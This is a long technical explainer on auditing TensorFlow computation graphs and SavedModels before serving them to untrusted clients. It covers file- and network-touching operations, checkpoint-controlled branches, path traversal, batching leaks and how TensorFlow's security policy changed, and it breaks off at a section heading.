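# Auditing computation graphs before exposing a model server to untrusted clients

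## Computation graphs, model servers and untrusted clients

A machine learning model in production is usually a program on disk. A *model server* is a process that loads such programs and runs them on requests that arrive over a network. For example, a client sends an image or a row of numbers, and the server returns a label or a score. Many servers take requests from people their operators do not know, some of whom may be hostile. A *graph audit* is an examination of the program before the server is exposed to these clients. It is meant to show that no permitted request can make the program do harm, such as overwriting a file, exhausting the machine's memory or disclosing one client's data to another.

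Computation graphs need auditing because they can do more than arithmetic. TensorFlow, the machine learning framework that Google released as open source in November 2015, represents a model as a graph of operations. An earlier version of its security policy, *Using TensorFlow Securely*, warned that a running graph may read and write files, send and receive data over the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The policy allowed operators to expose a model server directly to an untrusted network only after carefully auditing its graphs.

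### A graph with five nodes

A *computation graph* is a model in the form of a program whose steps are nodes. Each node carries out one *operation* (op for short), such as a matrix product or a file read. Edges carry arrays of numbers or strings, known as tensors, from one node to the next. A small function in TensorFlow's *Introduction to graphs and tf.function* makes a convenient example. It multiplies its input by a constant column of numbers and adds another constant. Leaving aside the bookkeeping nodes that TensorFlow adds, the graph has five nodes:

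| Node | Operation | Takes its input from | Output when the caller supplies (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Placeholder | the caller | the row (1, 2) |
| y | Constant | nothing | the column (2, 3) |
| b | Constant | nothing | 4 |
| product | Matrix product | x and y | 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 |
| sum | Addition | product and b | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The edges determine the order of execution. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) described the method when Google released the framework. For each node, TensorFlow keeps a count of the nodes it depends on that have not yet finished. In the example, x, y and b depend on nothing and can run immediately. The product starts with a count of two, which falls to zero when x and y have finished, and the sum runs last. The caller names the outputs to compute, and TensorFlow works backwards from them to find every node they depend on. It runs only those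 nodes, so a request for the product alone would not run the addition.

Unlike the example, real graphs can contain *variables*. Most tensors disappear when a run ends, but a variable gives access to a tensor that persists between runs, and operations such as Assign change its value. Real graphs can also branch and loop. The same TensorFlow guide shows the graph for a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A single node represents the choice and refers to two other functions, one for each branch, which are in a separate part of the graph file.

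An operation is a named, abstract step. A *kernel* is the compiled code that carries out an operation on a given device. One operation may have separate kernels for ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs), so the same graph may run different code on different hardware. Abadi and colleagues explain that the TensorFlow binary determines which operations and kernels exist, and that developers can link in more. A graph can therefore use only the operations in the binary that loads it.

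### What a saved model contains

In the five-node graph the numbers 2, 3 and 4 are constants. A trained model has far more of them, called parameters, and usually keeps them in variables. A *checkpoint* is a file of parameter values that TensorFlow loads into a graph. *SavedModel*, TensorFlow's on-disk format, puts the graph and the checkpoint together in one directory. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* walks through the contents using MobileNet, an image classifier with 83 trainable variables and 54 others:

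| Part of the directory | Contents |
|---|---|
| saved_model.pb | the graph, its functions and its signatures |
| variables | a checkpoint |
| assets | files that the graph uses, such as word lists for vocabulary tables |
| assets.extra (optional) | files that the graph does not use |
| fingerprint.pb | several 64-bit hashes that identify the contents |

TensorFlow ignores the optional assets.extra directory, but TensorFlow Serving, the serving system built around the framework, can use it. Its configuration guide includes a setting that warms up a model with recorded requests from that directory. A single SavedModel can also hold several variants of a model under different tags, though this is rare.

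The directory holds none of the Python code that built the model. To make a graph, TensorFlow runs the Python function once and records the TensorFlow operations it performs. In the introductory guide's example, a function containing a print statement is called three times but prints its message only once, because the print statement ran during the recording and was not added to the graph. An auditor who read the Python source would therefore be reading a different program from the one the server runs.

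A *signature* is a named entry point that specifies which inputs a client supplies and which outputs it receives. An example model in the SavedModel guide has two functions: one multiplies its input by a variable, and the other overwrites that variable. A Python programmer who loads the model can call both. An input of 3 gives 3 when the variable is 1, but 6 after a call sets the variable to 2. The model is then exported with a signature for the multiplication only, and TensorFlow Serving uses signatures to determine which functions to offer. If the export had also included a signature for the overwriting function, one client could have changed the answers that every later client received.

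Other frameworks store graphs in their own ways. TorchScript is a format for models built in PyTorch, the other widely used framework, and *On the Cost of Model-Serving Frameworks* (2024) lists it as a way to deploy them. A TorchScript file holds the model's code, in a restricted form of Python, and its parameters. An interpreter runs that code without the original Python program. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format that many frameworks can write and many runtimes can read. An ONNX file lists nodes that name operations, mostly from a published standard set, and the runtime that loads the file supplies the kernels.

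### From request to reply

The standard program in TensorFlow Serving is ModelServer. Olston, Fiedel and colleagues (2017), in *TensorFlow-Serving*, describe how it gets its models: one component watches a directory for new versions, others load them, and a manager hands out access to whatever is in memory. All this happens before a client asks for anything. A prediction request then goes through the following steps, which the performance guide for TensorFlow Serving sets out for version 2.0.0:

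1. The client names a model, and if it likes a version and a signature, and supplies input values.
2. The server looks up the model and obtains a handle to the session in which the graph is already loaded.
3. The server checks the request and prepares the inputs.
4. TensorFlow runs the part of the graph that the outputs depend on.
5. The server converts the outputs into a reply and sends it.

A client may also list the outputs it wants. According to the interface documentation on pkg.go.dev, the input and output names in a request are aliases, which the signature maps to real tensors in the graph. The client cannot request an arbitrary node in the middle of the graph.

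TensorFlow's *RESTful API* uses a toy model that halves a number and adds three. A client that sends 1, 2 and 5 gets back 3.5, 4 and 5.5. A client that requests a model called "half", which the server has not loaded, gets an error indicating that no such model exists.

Servers often combine several requests, possibly from different clients, into one array and pass it through the graph. Such a set of requests is called a *batch*. Servers do this because GPUs handle one large array far more efficiently than many small ones. Suppose one client of the five-node graph sends (1, 2) and another sends (3, 4). The server stacks the two rows, the matrix product gives 8 and 18, and the addition gives 12 and 22. The server then returns 12 to the first client and 22 to the second. In this graph, neither row affects the other's result.

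In ModelServer this kind of batching is off until the operator sets a flag. The server then combines requests that arrive within a set period, up to a maximum batch size, which is 128 in the sample configuration. It can keep separate queues for each model and version. Olston and colleagues also describe a newer method that uses Batch and Unbatch operations inside the graph to combine requests for only part of the computation. Whoever writes the graph decides whether to include these operations, so requests may be combined even when the server's flag is off.

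### Clients, suppliers and operators

A model server involves three parties, though one person or company may be more than one of them. The *client* chooses the values in each input array and often the array's size. For example, MobileNet's signature returns 1,000 scores per image and leaves the number of images open. Clients can also choose among the loaded models and signatures and, according to TensorFlow's *Architecture*, request either the latest version of a model or a specific one. They decide how many requests to send and when. An *untrusted client* is anyone who can send requests and may be hostile, but who does not choose the graph.

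The *model supplier* provides the graph or its parameters. TensorFlow's operations are powerful enough that its developers think an operator who loads an untrusted graph should assume it can execute arbitrary code.

Depending on the graph, an untrusted checkpoint can be unsafe even if the graph itself is unchanged. TensorFlow's earlier security policy gives the example of a graph that uses a variable's value to choose between a harmless branch and an unsafe one. The checkpoint contains that value, so whoever writes the checkpoint picks the branch. The later version of the policy gives the example of a model that builds a file path from a string variable. A malicious checkpoint could redirect that model's reads and writes to other files.

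The *operator* runs the server and chooses which models to load, which directories to load them from, whether to batch requests, which network ports to open and what permissions the process has. Some of these choices also determine who counts as a supplier. By default, ModelServer polls each model's directory and serves the version with the largest number, so anyone who can write to the directory can put a new graph into service.

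A company that trains and serves its own model is both supplier and operator, and its clients are the only outsiders. A company that downloads a published model also has an outside supplier. In a hosting service such as Google's TFS2, which Olston and colleagues describe, users upload models for the service to run. Those users are suppliers even if they also send requests, so the operator cannot treat them as clients who only choose inputs.

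### TensorFlow's two servers

TensorFlow has two kinds of server, which give clients very different powers. One is tf.train.Server, now called tf.distribute.Server, which lets several machines train a model together (TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.Server*). Its clients send it programs. Under the protocol defined in TensorFlow's *master_service.proto* (2016), a client opens a session and may send an initial graph with that first call. The client can add nodes later, and it then asks the server to run the graph on inputs that the client supplies.

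This is sensible for a training cluster, where the machines all work for the same person, but dangerous on an open network. The server has no authorization protocol by default, sends its messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere and runs the graphs it receives without checking them. Both versions of the security policy restrict it to internal communication because anyone who can reach it can execute arbitrary code with the privileges of its process.

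ModelServer has no built-in authentication by default, so anyone who can connect to it can run the models it already has. A prediction request can contain a model name and input values, but not a graph. The earlier policy likewise stated that an attacker could run ModelServer's graphs on hostile inputs but could not execute arbitrary graphs. The management interface needs separate protection because callers can use it to change the list of models.

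This difference determines whether an audit is possible. An auditor wants to establish that running a graph does no harm for any request its signatures permit. With ModelServer, the graph is on disk before the first request arrives. The set of permitted requests may be enormous, but the graph is finite, so the auditor can list its operations and ask what each could do with inputs the client chooses.

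With tf.train.Server, the client sends the graph as part of the request. An audit would have to show that every graph a client could build from the operations in the binary is safe, and that is false because some of those operations write files or open connections by design. Examining graphs the server has already run would not help, since a client can send a different one. The operator therefore has to prevent untrusted clients from reaching the server at all.

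Even with ModelServer, the graph stays fixed only if the operator keeps it fixed. Olston and colleagues mention models whose training produces a new version every few minutes. If new versions change only the parameters, an audit of the graph still applies, provided its reasoning holds for any parameters the supplier might send. If the graph changes too, someone has to audit it again. ModelServer lets the operator pin a particular version. An operator who audits version 42 but leaves the default setting in place will serve version 43 soon after it appears in the directory, even if no one has audited it.

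## What "audited to be safe" means

TensorFlow's earlier security policy required a publicly exposed ModelServer to run only graphs "carefully audited to be safe", but it gave no list of properties to check and no method for checking them. It did describe most of what an audit would have to rule out. A graph whose operations all work as specified may still use files and the network, deadlock, loop forever or run out of memory. The policy also called a model secure if it can safely process untrusted inputs "assuming there are no bugs". The later version of the policy adds the concern that when several parties share a server, one might gain access to another's data.

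These passages supply the parts of a definition. A model is safe to expose if, for a fixed graph, fixed parameters and fixed server settings, every request that the server permits meets three conditions:

- It causes no side effect outside a set that the operator has stated in advance. A *side effect* is anything a graph does besides returning its outputs, such as writing a file or opening a connection.
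- It finishes within a stated time and a stated amount of memory.
- It reveals nothing about other clients' requests and changes nothing about the answers they get.

The definition assumes that every kernel does what its operation's specification describes. An audit is an attempt to show that a particular model meets the definition.

CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), a vulnerability notice, warned that users may expect a pretrained model to do nothing except compute a prediction. An audit checks whether the model does anything else. Some models have side effects on purpose, such as printing a message to the server's log, so the definition lets the operator state which side effects are acceptable.

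The five-node graph, which multiplies a row of two numbers by a constant column and adds 4, nearly passes as it stands. None of its operations touches a file or the network, so the set of acceptable side effects can be empty. It has no variables, so no data carries over from one request to the next, and each row in a batch gets its own answer. But its time and memory use grow with the number of rows, which the client chooses, and 100 million rows of two 4-byte numbers take up 800 megabytes. The graph stays within a stated amount of memory only if the server limits the size of a request.

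Whether a graph passes an audit can also depend on other server settings, such as batching. For example, a graph might subtract the average of all rows from each row. If every request contains one client's data and runs alone, no client can affect another, so the graph would pass. With batching on, each client's answer depends on what the others in the batch sent, so the same graph would fail.

### Malware scans, robustness tests and bug hunts

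Operators may already run other checks on their models, and a model can pass all of them and still be unsafe to expose.

Malware scanners look for harm that a supplier has deliberately put into a model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models from three public platforms and found 41 malicious ones. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of these. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads each model, runs it on an invented input such as a random image, and records its requests to the operating system. It flags a model only when something harmful happens, which avoids false alarms about dangerous functions that don't run.

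Dormant functions are a main concern in a graph audit. Suppose an honest developer writes a model that saves its results under a file name taken from the request. The model contains no malware, and a run on made-up input may do nothing alarming, but a hostile client could make it overwrite another file. A graph audit also differs from a malware scan in that it defends against clients rather than whoever published the model.

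Safe file formats are meant to protect the server while it loads a model. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested two tools designed to provide this protection: the safe mode of Keras, a programming interface closely tied to TensorFlow, and Skops, a library for saving models built with scikit-learn. Both rely on storing models as structured data instead of code, but the researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which could let a crafted model run arbitrary code during loading. Even with a flawless loader, an audit would still be needed, because a correctly loaded graph can write files when it runs.

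Accuracy tests measure whether a model's answers are right, and adversarial robustness tests measure whether they stay right when someone has subtly altered the input to fool the model. A spam filter that is wrong half the time can pass a graph audit, because the audit measures neither of these. An excellent image classifier fails the audit if it saves every client's picture to a folder that other clients can read.

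Researchers who look for bugs in a framework examine the code underneath the graph. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017) described a dozen flaws in several frameworks, including bugs that crash a program, make it loop forever or exhaust its memory. Some memory bugs could let an attacker overwrite a classification result, so a model can give a wrong answer even when its graph and parameters are sound.

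The earlier TensorFlow policy gave an example of each kind of problem. A FileWriter operation that writes a file is working as intended, so it is not a vulnerability in TensorFlow, and whoever audits the graph is responsible for dealing with it. A matrix product that lets someone execute arbitrary code is a vulnerability, and the framework's developers are responsible for fixing it. An auditor has to assume the kernels are correct because checking a graph does not include checking all the compiled code that runs it.

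### Why the policy recommended a sandbox as well

The earlier policy did not treat a secure model as sufficient protection. Its argument about untrusted inputs runs as follows:

1. It is possible to write models that safely process untrusted inputs, as long as there are no bugs.
2. It is easy to write models that are unsafe with such inputs.
3. Any sufficiently complex software has bugs, and a hostile input could trigger one in TensorFlow or in a library it uses.
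4. Operators should therefore not rely on the model alone. They should put the parts of a system that handle untrusted inputs in a *sandbox*, an enforced limit on what a process may ask of the operating system.

The five-node graph supports the claim that secure models are possible, at least with a limit on request size. Insecure models are easy to write, which is a reason to audit, and a perfect audit would catch them. It would not protect against bugs in the kernels, because its result depends on the kernels being correct. The recommendation to use a sandbox therefore still applies to a model that has passed.

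There is plenty of evidence for such bugs. stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*, a vulnerability tracker, lists 201 TensorFlow vulnerabilities for 2021, 164 for 2022, 22 for 2023, and three for 2024 and 2025 combined. Better code may partly explain the decline, but TensorFlow's developers also narrowed their definition of a vulnerability around this time, so the lower counts are weak evidence that few bugs remain.

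A sandbox cannot replace the audit. It restricts how a process interacts with the operating system, but data can pass from one client's request to another's within a single process, without involving the operating system. If the sandbox allows a model to write to a folder, a client can still misuse that access.

TensorFlow's developers compared running a graph to running a program in an interpreted language such as Python. A careful programmer can write Python that handles hostile input safely, for example by sanitizing strings and checking input sizes. But it is very easy to write Python that doesn't, and a bug in the interpreter or a library can make even careful code unsafe. The same is true of graphs. The five-node graph needs a size check, and a graph that builds a file path from a client's string needs to sanitize that string.

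In one respect, a saved graph is easier to audit than a Python program. Its nodes specify their operations before the first request arrives, and clients can't add to them except through rare operations that accept another program as input. A Python program can build a function's name while it runs and then call that function, so its source code may not show everything it will call.

Some formats restrict graphs further. *TorchLean* (2026), which defines neural networks in the proof language Lean, describes an ONNX graph as a computation without side effects. Digregorio and colleagues note that ONNX limits a model to predefined operations but that external libraries can add more. A server operator relying on the format therefore has to check that a model uses only the standard operations.

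### A checkpoint that chooses the branch

The hardest case in TensorFlow's earlier policy is a graph in which a checkpoint value determines whether a harmless or an unsafe branch runs. This can arise when an operator accepts outsiders' checkpoints to compare how well they work with one fixed architecture.

Suppose the variable is called *mode*. When it is 0, the graph doubles the client's number and returns the result. When it is 1, the graph does the same but also writes the number to a file. No signature lets a client change the variable. Two checkpoints for this graph might differ only in that one value:

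| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *mode* | 0 | 1 |
| Reply to a client that sends 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Side effect | none | writes a file |

Abadi and colleagues explain how TensorFlow keeps the unused branch from running. A Switch operation uses a control value to pass its data to only one of two outputs. The other output gets a "dead" value, which spreads from node to node until it reaches a Merge operation, where the branches rejoin. With checkpoint A, the file-writing operation receives a dead value, so it does not execute.

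The model passes an audit with checkpoint A, because no request can make it write a file, but with checkpoint B every request writes one. The graph file and the replies are the same in both cases, so comparing graph files or testing outputs would not reveal the difference. An audit result therefore has to apply to a graph and its parameters together.

The operator can handle this by approving one checkpoint at a time, recording hashes of the checkpoint and the graph, and repeating the audit when either changes. Alternatively, the operator can require the graph to be safe with any parameters. The auditor then assumes that both branches can run, so the example fails until its developer removes the file-writing branch. This stricter standard suits models that often receive new parameters.

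But assuming that every branch can run does not cover everything a checkpoint can do. If a model builds a file path from a string variable, as in the later policy's example, an auditor who wants a result that holds for any parameters must also assume that the path could be any path.

In the example with the two checkpoints, the operator wrote the code, and the danger came from the numbers in the parameter file. This complicates a common view of formats that store only numerical parameters. Digregorio and colleagues describe these formats as inherently security-oriented, and add that they merely shift the problem of trust to the model's code, which may come from an unverified source.

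### Why no procedure can decide safety exactly

An automated tool could do much of the work of checking whether a graph is safe if the graph has no loops. *TorchLean* treats such a graph as a function that gives one result for every input, computed by evaluating the nodes in order. Each operation runs at most once, so an auditor who knows the largest permitted input can add up the time and memory the graph needs.

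TensorFlow graphs can also contain loops. Abadi and colleagues describe the Enter, Leave and NextIteration operations, which the framework uses to represent while-loops in a graph. The number of repetitions can depend on the client's data. In both TensorFlow and ONNX, a single node can represent an entire loop, with the body stored separately, so a graph may loop even if its edges never lead back to an earlier node.

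With loops, branches and storage, a graph can in principle carry out any computation. *NDT* (2017) gives a short argument for this based on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Arrays of tensors act as the machine's tape, variables record its state, and branches and loops make up its table of instructions. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) outlines a more rigorous construction by Siegelmann and Sontag for recurrent neural networks, which apply the same step repeatedly. Because such networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, some questions about them are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

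The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem: whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. The same is true of graph safety, as a short argument shows:

1. Suppose a tool could tell, for any graph, whether some request makes it write a file.
2. Take any program and build a graph that first runs this program in a loop, ignoring the client's input, and then writes a file.
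3. The graph writes a file if the program stops, and otherwise it never gets that far.
4. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether the program stops. Since no algorithm can do this for every program, the tool cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this result to every question about a program's behavior, apart from those with the same answer for all programs.

These proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which real servers lack. If the operator sets a time limit and a maximum request size, an auditor could in theory test every permitted request by running it up to the time limit. There are too many requests to do this in practice. Even the five-node graph, given a single row of two 32-bit numbers, has about 18 quintillion possible requests, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

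It is much easier to check what a graph contains than what it does. A simple program can list every node, including those in separately stored functions, and compare their operations with a list of operations that write files. If nothing matches and the list is complete, no request can make the graph write a file, however its loops and branches behave. This method rejects some safe graphs, such as the branching example with checkpoint A, but it can accept a dangerous one only if the list is incomplete.

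Rejecting safe models can cause problems when they come from strangers. Ali and Case report that PickleBall, a tool that lets a model file use only approved Python functions while loading, blocked the malicious files in its evaluation but also failed to load 20% of benign models. There are more options when the operator wrote the model, because the developer can remove the flagged operation, or the auditor can examine that node by hand and try to show that no permitted request reaches it.

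The earlier TensorFlow policy mentioned allowing only a few safe operations as a common way to run untrusted graphs. TensorFlow's developers considered this possible in theory but still recommended a sandbox. Listing the operations that touch files or the network also does not show that a graph meets the other conditions, since a graph that only does arithmetic can exhaust a server's memory.

### What changed when TensorFlow rewrote its policy

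TensorFlow's developers rewrote the policy between the end of March 2023 and mid-April 2024, and by June 2026 the sentence about audited graphs was gone. A software package dated 26 November 2019 contains the earlier text, and *on malicious models* (5stars217, 2023) still paraphrased it as the current position on 30 March 2023. The CERT Coordination Center quoted the new wording in its April 2024 notice and referred to an "earlier version" that emphasized the same sentence, which suggests that the developers had already revised the new text once.

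The rewrite may well date from before 22 February 2024, when developers added a section on shared servers to Keras' *Security Policy*. The section's wording on isolating tenants is nearly the same as in TensorFlow's new text. This is only a hint, since the wording could have originated with Keras.

The two versions differ on several points that matter for an audit:

| Question | Earlier policy | Policy in June 2026 |
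|---|---|---|
| May a ModelServer face an untrusted network? | Yes, if its graphs have passed a careful audit | No explicit answer |
| How should operators treat an untrusted graph? | Assume it can execute arbitrary code, and always use a sandbox | Treat it as untrusted code, and use a sandbox |
| Can operators screen untrusted models? | Allowing only a few safe operations is possible in theory, but use a sandbox too | There are "no good ways" to detect malicious ones, so use a sandbox |
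| Are untrusted checkpoints safe? | It depends on the graph, so audit it and use a sandbox | It depends on the graph or code |
| When is harmful behavior a vulnerability in TensorFlow? | When it falls outside an operation's specification | Only when it occurs in a use that the policy describes as safe |

The new wording changes little for operators who run other people's models. Both versions tell them to assume the models are unsafe and run them in a sandbox. The new one mainly clarifies who is responsible if they do not. When the CERT Coordination Center warned that Keras models could carry arbitrary Python code, Google wanted to treat the issue as already covered by TensorFlow's documentation and therefore not a vulnerability. The center assigned it a vulnerability identifier anyway, to prompt users to upgrade to a version of Keras with a safer default.

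TensorFlow's new policy is less discouraging than it may appear for an operator who wrote the model. It equates *untrusted* models with untrusted code, and a model that the operator built and kept under control is not untrusted. The remark that there are no good ways to detect malicious models comes from a passage about customers who share models on a common server, where the difficulty is recognizing a stranger's bad intentions. An operator auditing their own model instead has to find out whether a hostile client could misuse it, and can change the graph if the answer is unclear.

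Such an operator, however, no longer has the developers' explicit statement that an audited ModelServer is safe to expose to the public. In the new policy, the developers still expect servers to receive untrusted inputs, and they list several data formats that they consider safe for this purpose. But they make operators responsible for isolating tenants from one another, and they do not count one model's ability to crash the whole server as a vulnerability.

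The rewrite also added advice against serving models in eager mode, in which TensorFlow runs each operation as soon as Python code calls it. Eager mode skips some of TensorFlow's checks on array shapes. The developers expect the effect on security to be small, but an operator who audits a saved graph and then serves the model in eager mode is running it under different conditions from those of the audit.

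## Operations that read files, write files or use the network

The first condition for a safe model is that no request causes a side effect the operator has not accepted. Most operations, such as matrix multiplication, cannot cause side effects. An auditor can find the exceptions by name, but determining whether a client could misuse them is harder.

ReadFile, a typical example, takes a file name as a string and returns the file's contents as a string. According to TensorFlow's reference page for *tf.io.read_file*, it is usually the first step in preparing a model's input. ReadFile has the same permissions as the server process, so it can open the server's private keys as well as image files. The file name is an input tensor, so an auditor who finds a ReadFile node has to trace that input back through the graph to find out which file it reads.

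### The main families

The table covers the main families of TensorFlow's own operations. If developers have linked other operations into a server's binary, the auditor has to add them.

| Operations | What they can reach | Ordinary use | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadFile | The full contents of any file the server process can read | Loading pictures or text | Where the file name comes from, and whether the contents can affect a reply |
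| WriteFile | Any file the process can write, including new files in new folders | Saving results | Where the file name and the contents come from |
| MatchingFiles | The names of files that fit a pattern | Collecting training files | Where the pattern comes from, and whether the names can affect a reply |
| SaveV2, SaveSlices, MergeV2Checkpoints | Checkpoint files; merging can also delete folders | Saving parameters | Whether a request can run them, and where the path comes from |
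| RestoreV2 | The contents of any checkpoint the process can read | Loading parameters | Whether a request can run it, and where the path comes from |
| Dataset readers, such as FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | The contents of files, one record at a time | Feeding data to a model in training | Why the served model still needs them, and where the file names come from |
| InitializeTableFromTextFile | The lines of a text file | Loading vocabularies and lists of labels | Which file it reads, and whether that file belongs to the model |
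| PrintV2 | The server's log, or a file | Debugging messages | The destination, and whether the messages include clients' data |
| DebugIdentity, DebugIdentityV2 | A file or a network address | Inspecting values during development | Why the served model has them at all |
| RpcClient, RpcCall | Another server | Dividing work between machines | The address, and what data the call sends |
| EagerPyFunc, PyFunc | Python code outside the graph | Steps that are hard to write in TensorFlow | Which Python code they call |

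WriteFile can create folders as well as files, according to TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.io.write_file*. The most sensitive folder on a model server may be the one that holds the models, because a graph that can write there could put a new, unaudited version into service. The server only needs to read this folder, so the operator can deny it write access.

MatchingFiles accepts wildcards in the last part of a path but not in the folder names before it, according to TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.MatchingFiles*. The names of the files it finds can be confidential, even though it does not open the files. For example, a hospital might name scans after patients.

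Operations that save and restore parameters are harder to rule out, because an ordinary SavedModel contains them. TensorFlow uses RestoreV2 to load the checkpoint before any client connects. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.SaveV2* and *tf.raw_ops.RestoreV2* both list the beginning of the checkpoint's path as a string input, so a badly designed graph could take it from a client. The auditor has to confirm that no signature leads to these operations. MergeV2Checkpoints, which combines the metadata of a checkpoint split across several files, needs particular care because it can also delete the old folders. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.MergeV2Checkpoints* lists this option as on by default.

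*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) lists FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2, a dataset reader, among the operations that can read a file. Training programs need dataset readers to read large datasets. A served model usually gets its data from the request, so a dataset reader in its graph is often a leftover from training that the developer can remove.

A lookup table translates one set of values into another, such as words into numbers. In an example from TensorFlow's *tf.lookup.TextFileInitializer*, a file has the lines "emerson 10", "lake 20" and "palmer 30". Looking up "palmer" gives 30, and looking up a word not in the file gives a default value of -1. A served model normally fills its tables once, while loading, from files in the SavedModel's assets directory, so the model's supplier can influence the paths but clients cannot. According to *TensorFlow SavedModel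 Asset Path Resolution (Policy-Sensitive Hardening Report)*, an undated report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, TensorFlow 2.21.0 does not check that these paths stay inside the model's directory. The report is a weak source, but the auditor can easily take the precaution of reading the list of asset paths and rejecting any that lead outside that directory.

Printing and debugging operations store their destinations in *attributes*, which are settings that the developer fixed when building the graph, rather than in inputs, which arrive along edges while the graph runs. Clients therefore cannot change the destination of TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.PrintV2*, and the auditor can read it directly.

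The contents of the messages may be a bigger problem. PrintV2 is the operation behind the Python function tf.print, which developers use to inspect values while debugging. If a developer forgets to remove a line that prints the model's input, every request adds some of a client's data to the log. TensorFlow's *tf.print* says that the function prints only the first three and last three elements along each dimension by default. If a model takes six numbers about a loan applicant, all six are printed. PrintV2 can also write to a file, which other people or programs might be able to read.

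DebugIdentity sends a copy of its input to every address listed in one of its attributes. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.DebugIdentity* gives a file and a gRPC address as examples (gRPC is a protocol that programs use to call each other over a network). For the later version, *tf.raw_ops.DebugIdentityV2* gives only a file. Both operations return their input unchanged, so removing them does not change the model's answers, and a developer rarely has a reason to leave them in a model served to the public.

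Two further operations let a graph call functions on another server. In the example from TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.experimental.rpc.Client*, a program sends the numbers 2 and 3 to a server, which adds them and returns the result. A graph could send a client's input to another server in the same way. These operations are experimental, so the auditor should check whether the model server's binary includes them.

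A graph can also call back into Python through tf.py_function, which turns a Python function into a node. That function can do anything Python can. According to TensorFlow's *tf.py_function* documentation, a saved graph does not include the function's body, and the function must run in the same process as the Python program that created it. ModelServer does not run that program, so such a node would normally fail there. The risk is greater if the server is written in Python and has a function in memory that the node can call. In either case, the auditor cannot judge the code from the model file. It is best for the developer to rewrite the step with ordinary TensorFlow operations.

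### Where the path comes from

Whether a file operation is dangerous depends mostly on who controls its path. To find out, the auditor starts at the node's path input and follows the edges backwards until they end. They can end at a constant in the graph, at a parameter or at an input from the client:

| Source of the path | Who can change it | What the operation can open |
|---|---|---|
| A constant in the graph | Whoever can replace the graph | One known file |
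| A parameter | Whoever supplies the checkpoint | One known file with this checkpoint, and possibly any file with another |
| A client's input | Every client | Any file the server process can open, unless the graph restricts the choice |

A constant path is the easiest to approve, but the auditor still has to check what happens to the file's contents. Suppose a graph writes each client's text to the same file, and a second signature reads that file and returns it. Clients cannot choose the path, but each can read what the previous one sent. Even if nothing reads the file, every request overwrites it, and that is acceptable only if the operator has agreed to it.

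If a parameter holds a path, the auditor has to check the path again whenever the checkpoint changes. If the path never needs to change, the developer can replace the parameter with a constant, and an audit that has to hold for any checkpoint can then cover the operation.

Graphs often build a path from several pieces, and one untrusted piece can make the whole path unsafe. For example, if a graph adds a client's file name to the end of a fixed folder name, the client can reach files outside that folder by including "..", which refers to the parent folder, in the name. The graph would have to reject every form of such names, and the auditor would have to confirm that it does.

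It is safer not to accept file names at all. If a model needs to offer three vocabularies, the client can send 0, 1 or 2, and the graph can use that number to pick one of three constant paths. The auditor can then check all three.

JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, a notice from a software security company, also advises users to check paths and not just operation names, because many legitimate models contain ReadFile and WriteFile. Its example of a legitimate use is a model that reads its input data from a path the user supplies. That example is reasonable in a notice meant to protect users from malicious suppliers, since someone who runs a model on their own computer gains nothing by giving it a path to their own files. On a public server, however, the user is a stranger and the files belong to someone else, so a model that reads from a user-supplied path is one of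 the most dangerous things an auditor can find.

### An image classifier that takes a path

TensorFlow's page on ReadFile includes a short function that takes a file name, reads the file and decodes it as a PNG. Suppose a developer uses this function to load images for an image classifier and exports the two together, with a signature whose only input is the file name.

In a laboratory, it is convenient for a model to open pictures by file name. The pictures are on the same disk as the model, and a researcher can type a short name instead of sending a large file. Anyone who can use the model can already open the pictures, so the model gives nobody new access.

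The operator then puts the same model on a public server that also stores pictures from its clients. Clients cannot open files on this server themselves, but the classifier can open files for them. If the server's error messages distinguish between a missing file and one that is not a picture, clients can learn the following:

| Path in the request | What happens on the server | What the client learns |
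|---|---|---|
| The client's own picture | The graph reads and classifies it | The picture's label, as intended |
| Another client's picture | The graph reads and classifies it | The label of someone else's picture |
| A file that does not exist | ReadFile fails | That there is no such file |
| A settings file | ReadFile succeeds, but the decoder fails | That the file exists |
| A location on another machine | The server tries to contact that machine | Whether the file is available there |

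The classifier reduces each picture to a few scores, so none of these replies contains a file, but a label can still be sensitive if the pictures are medical scans. If the developer made a small change to the model so that it also returned the decoded picture, for a web page to show next to its label, clients could download any PNG the server can read. A text classifier that returned the passage it had read could disclose passwords.

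The graph cannot easily check whether a client is allowed to see a file, because it receives only the file name and not the client's identity.

The developer can fix this by changing the signature so that clients send the picture itself. This means removing ReadFile and connecting the new input directly to the PNG decoder. The rest of the classifier stays the same. Researchers can keep using their short file names if a small script on their own computers opens the file and sends its contents. Requests become much larger, so the operator has to limit their size.

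The new input also exposes the decoder to hostile files. TensorFlow's current security policy lists PNG, BMP and GIF images as safe to accept from untrusted sources, based on the security history of the libraries that handle them. JPEG is not on the list, so operators who accept JPEG images should decode them in a sandbox.

If the pictures have to stay on the server, a separate program can control access to them. The client sends this program a picture's identifier. The program checks that the client may use that picture and passes the picture's contents to the model, so the graph still contains no file operation.

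### When a file is on another machine

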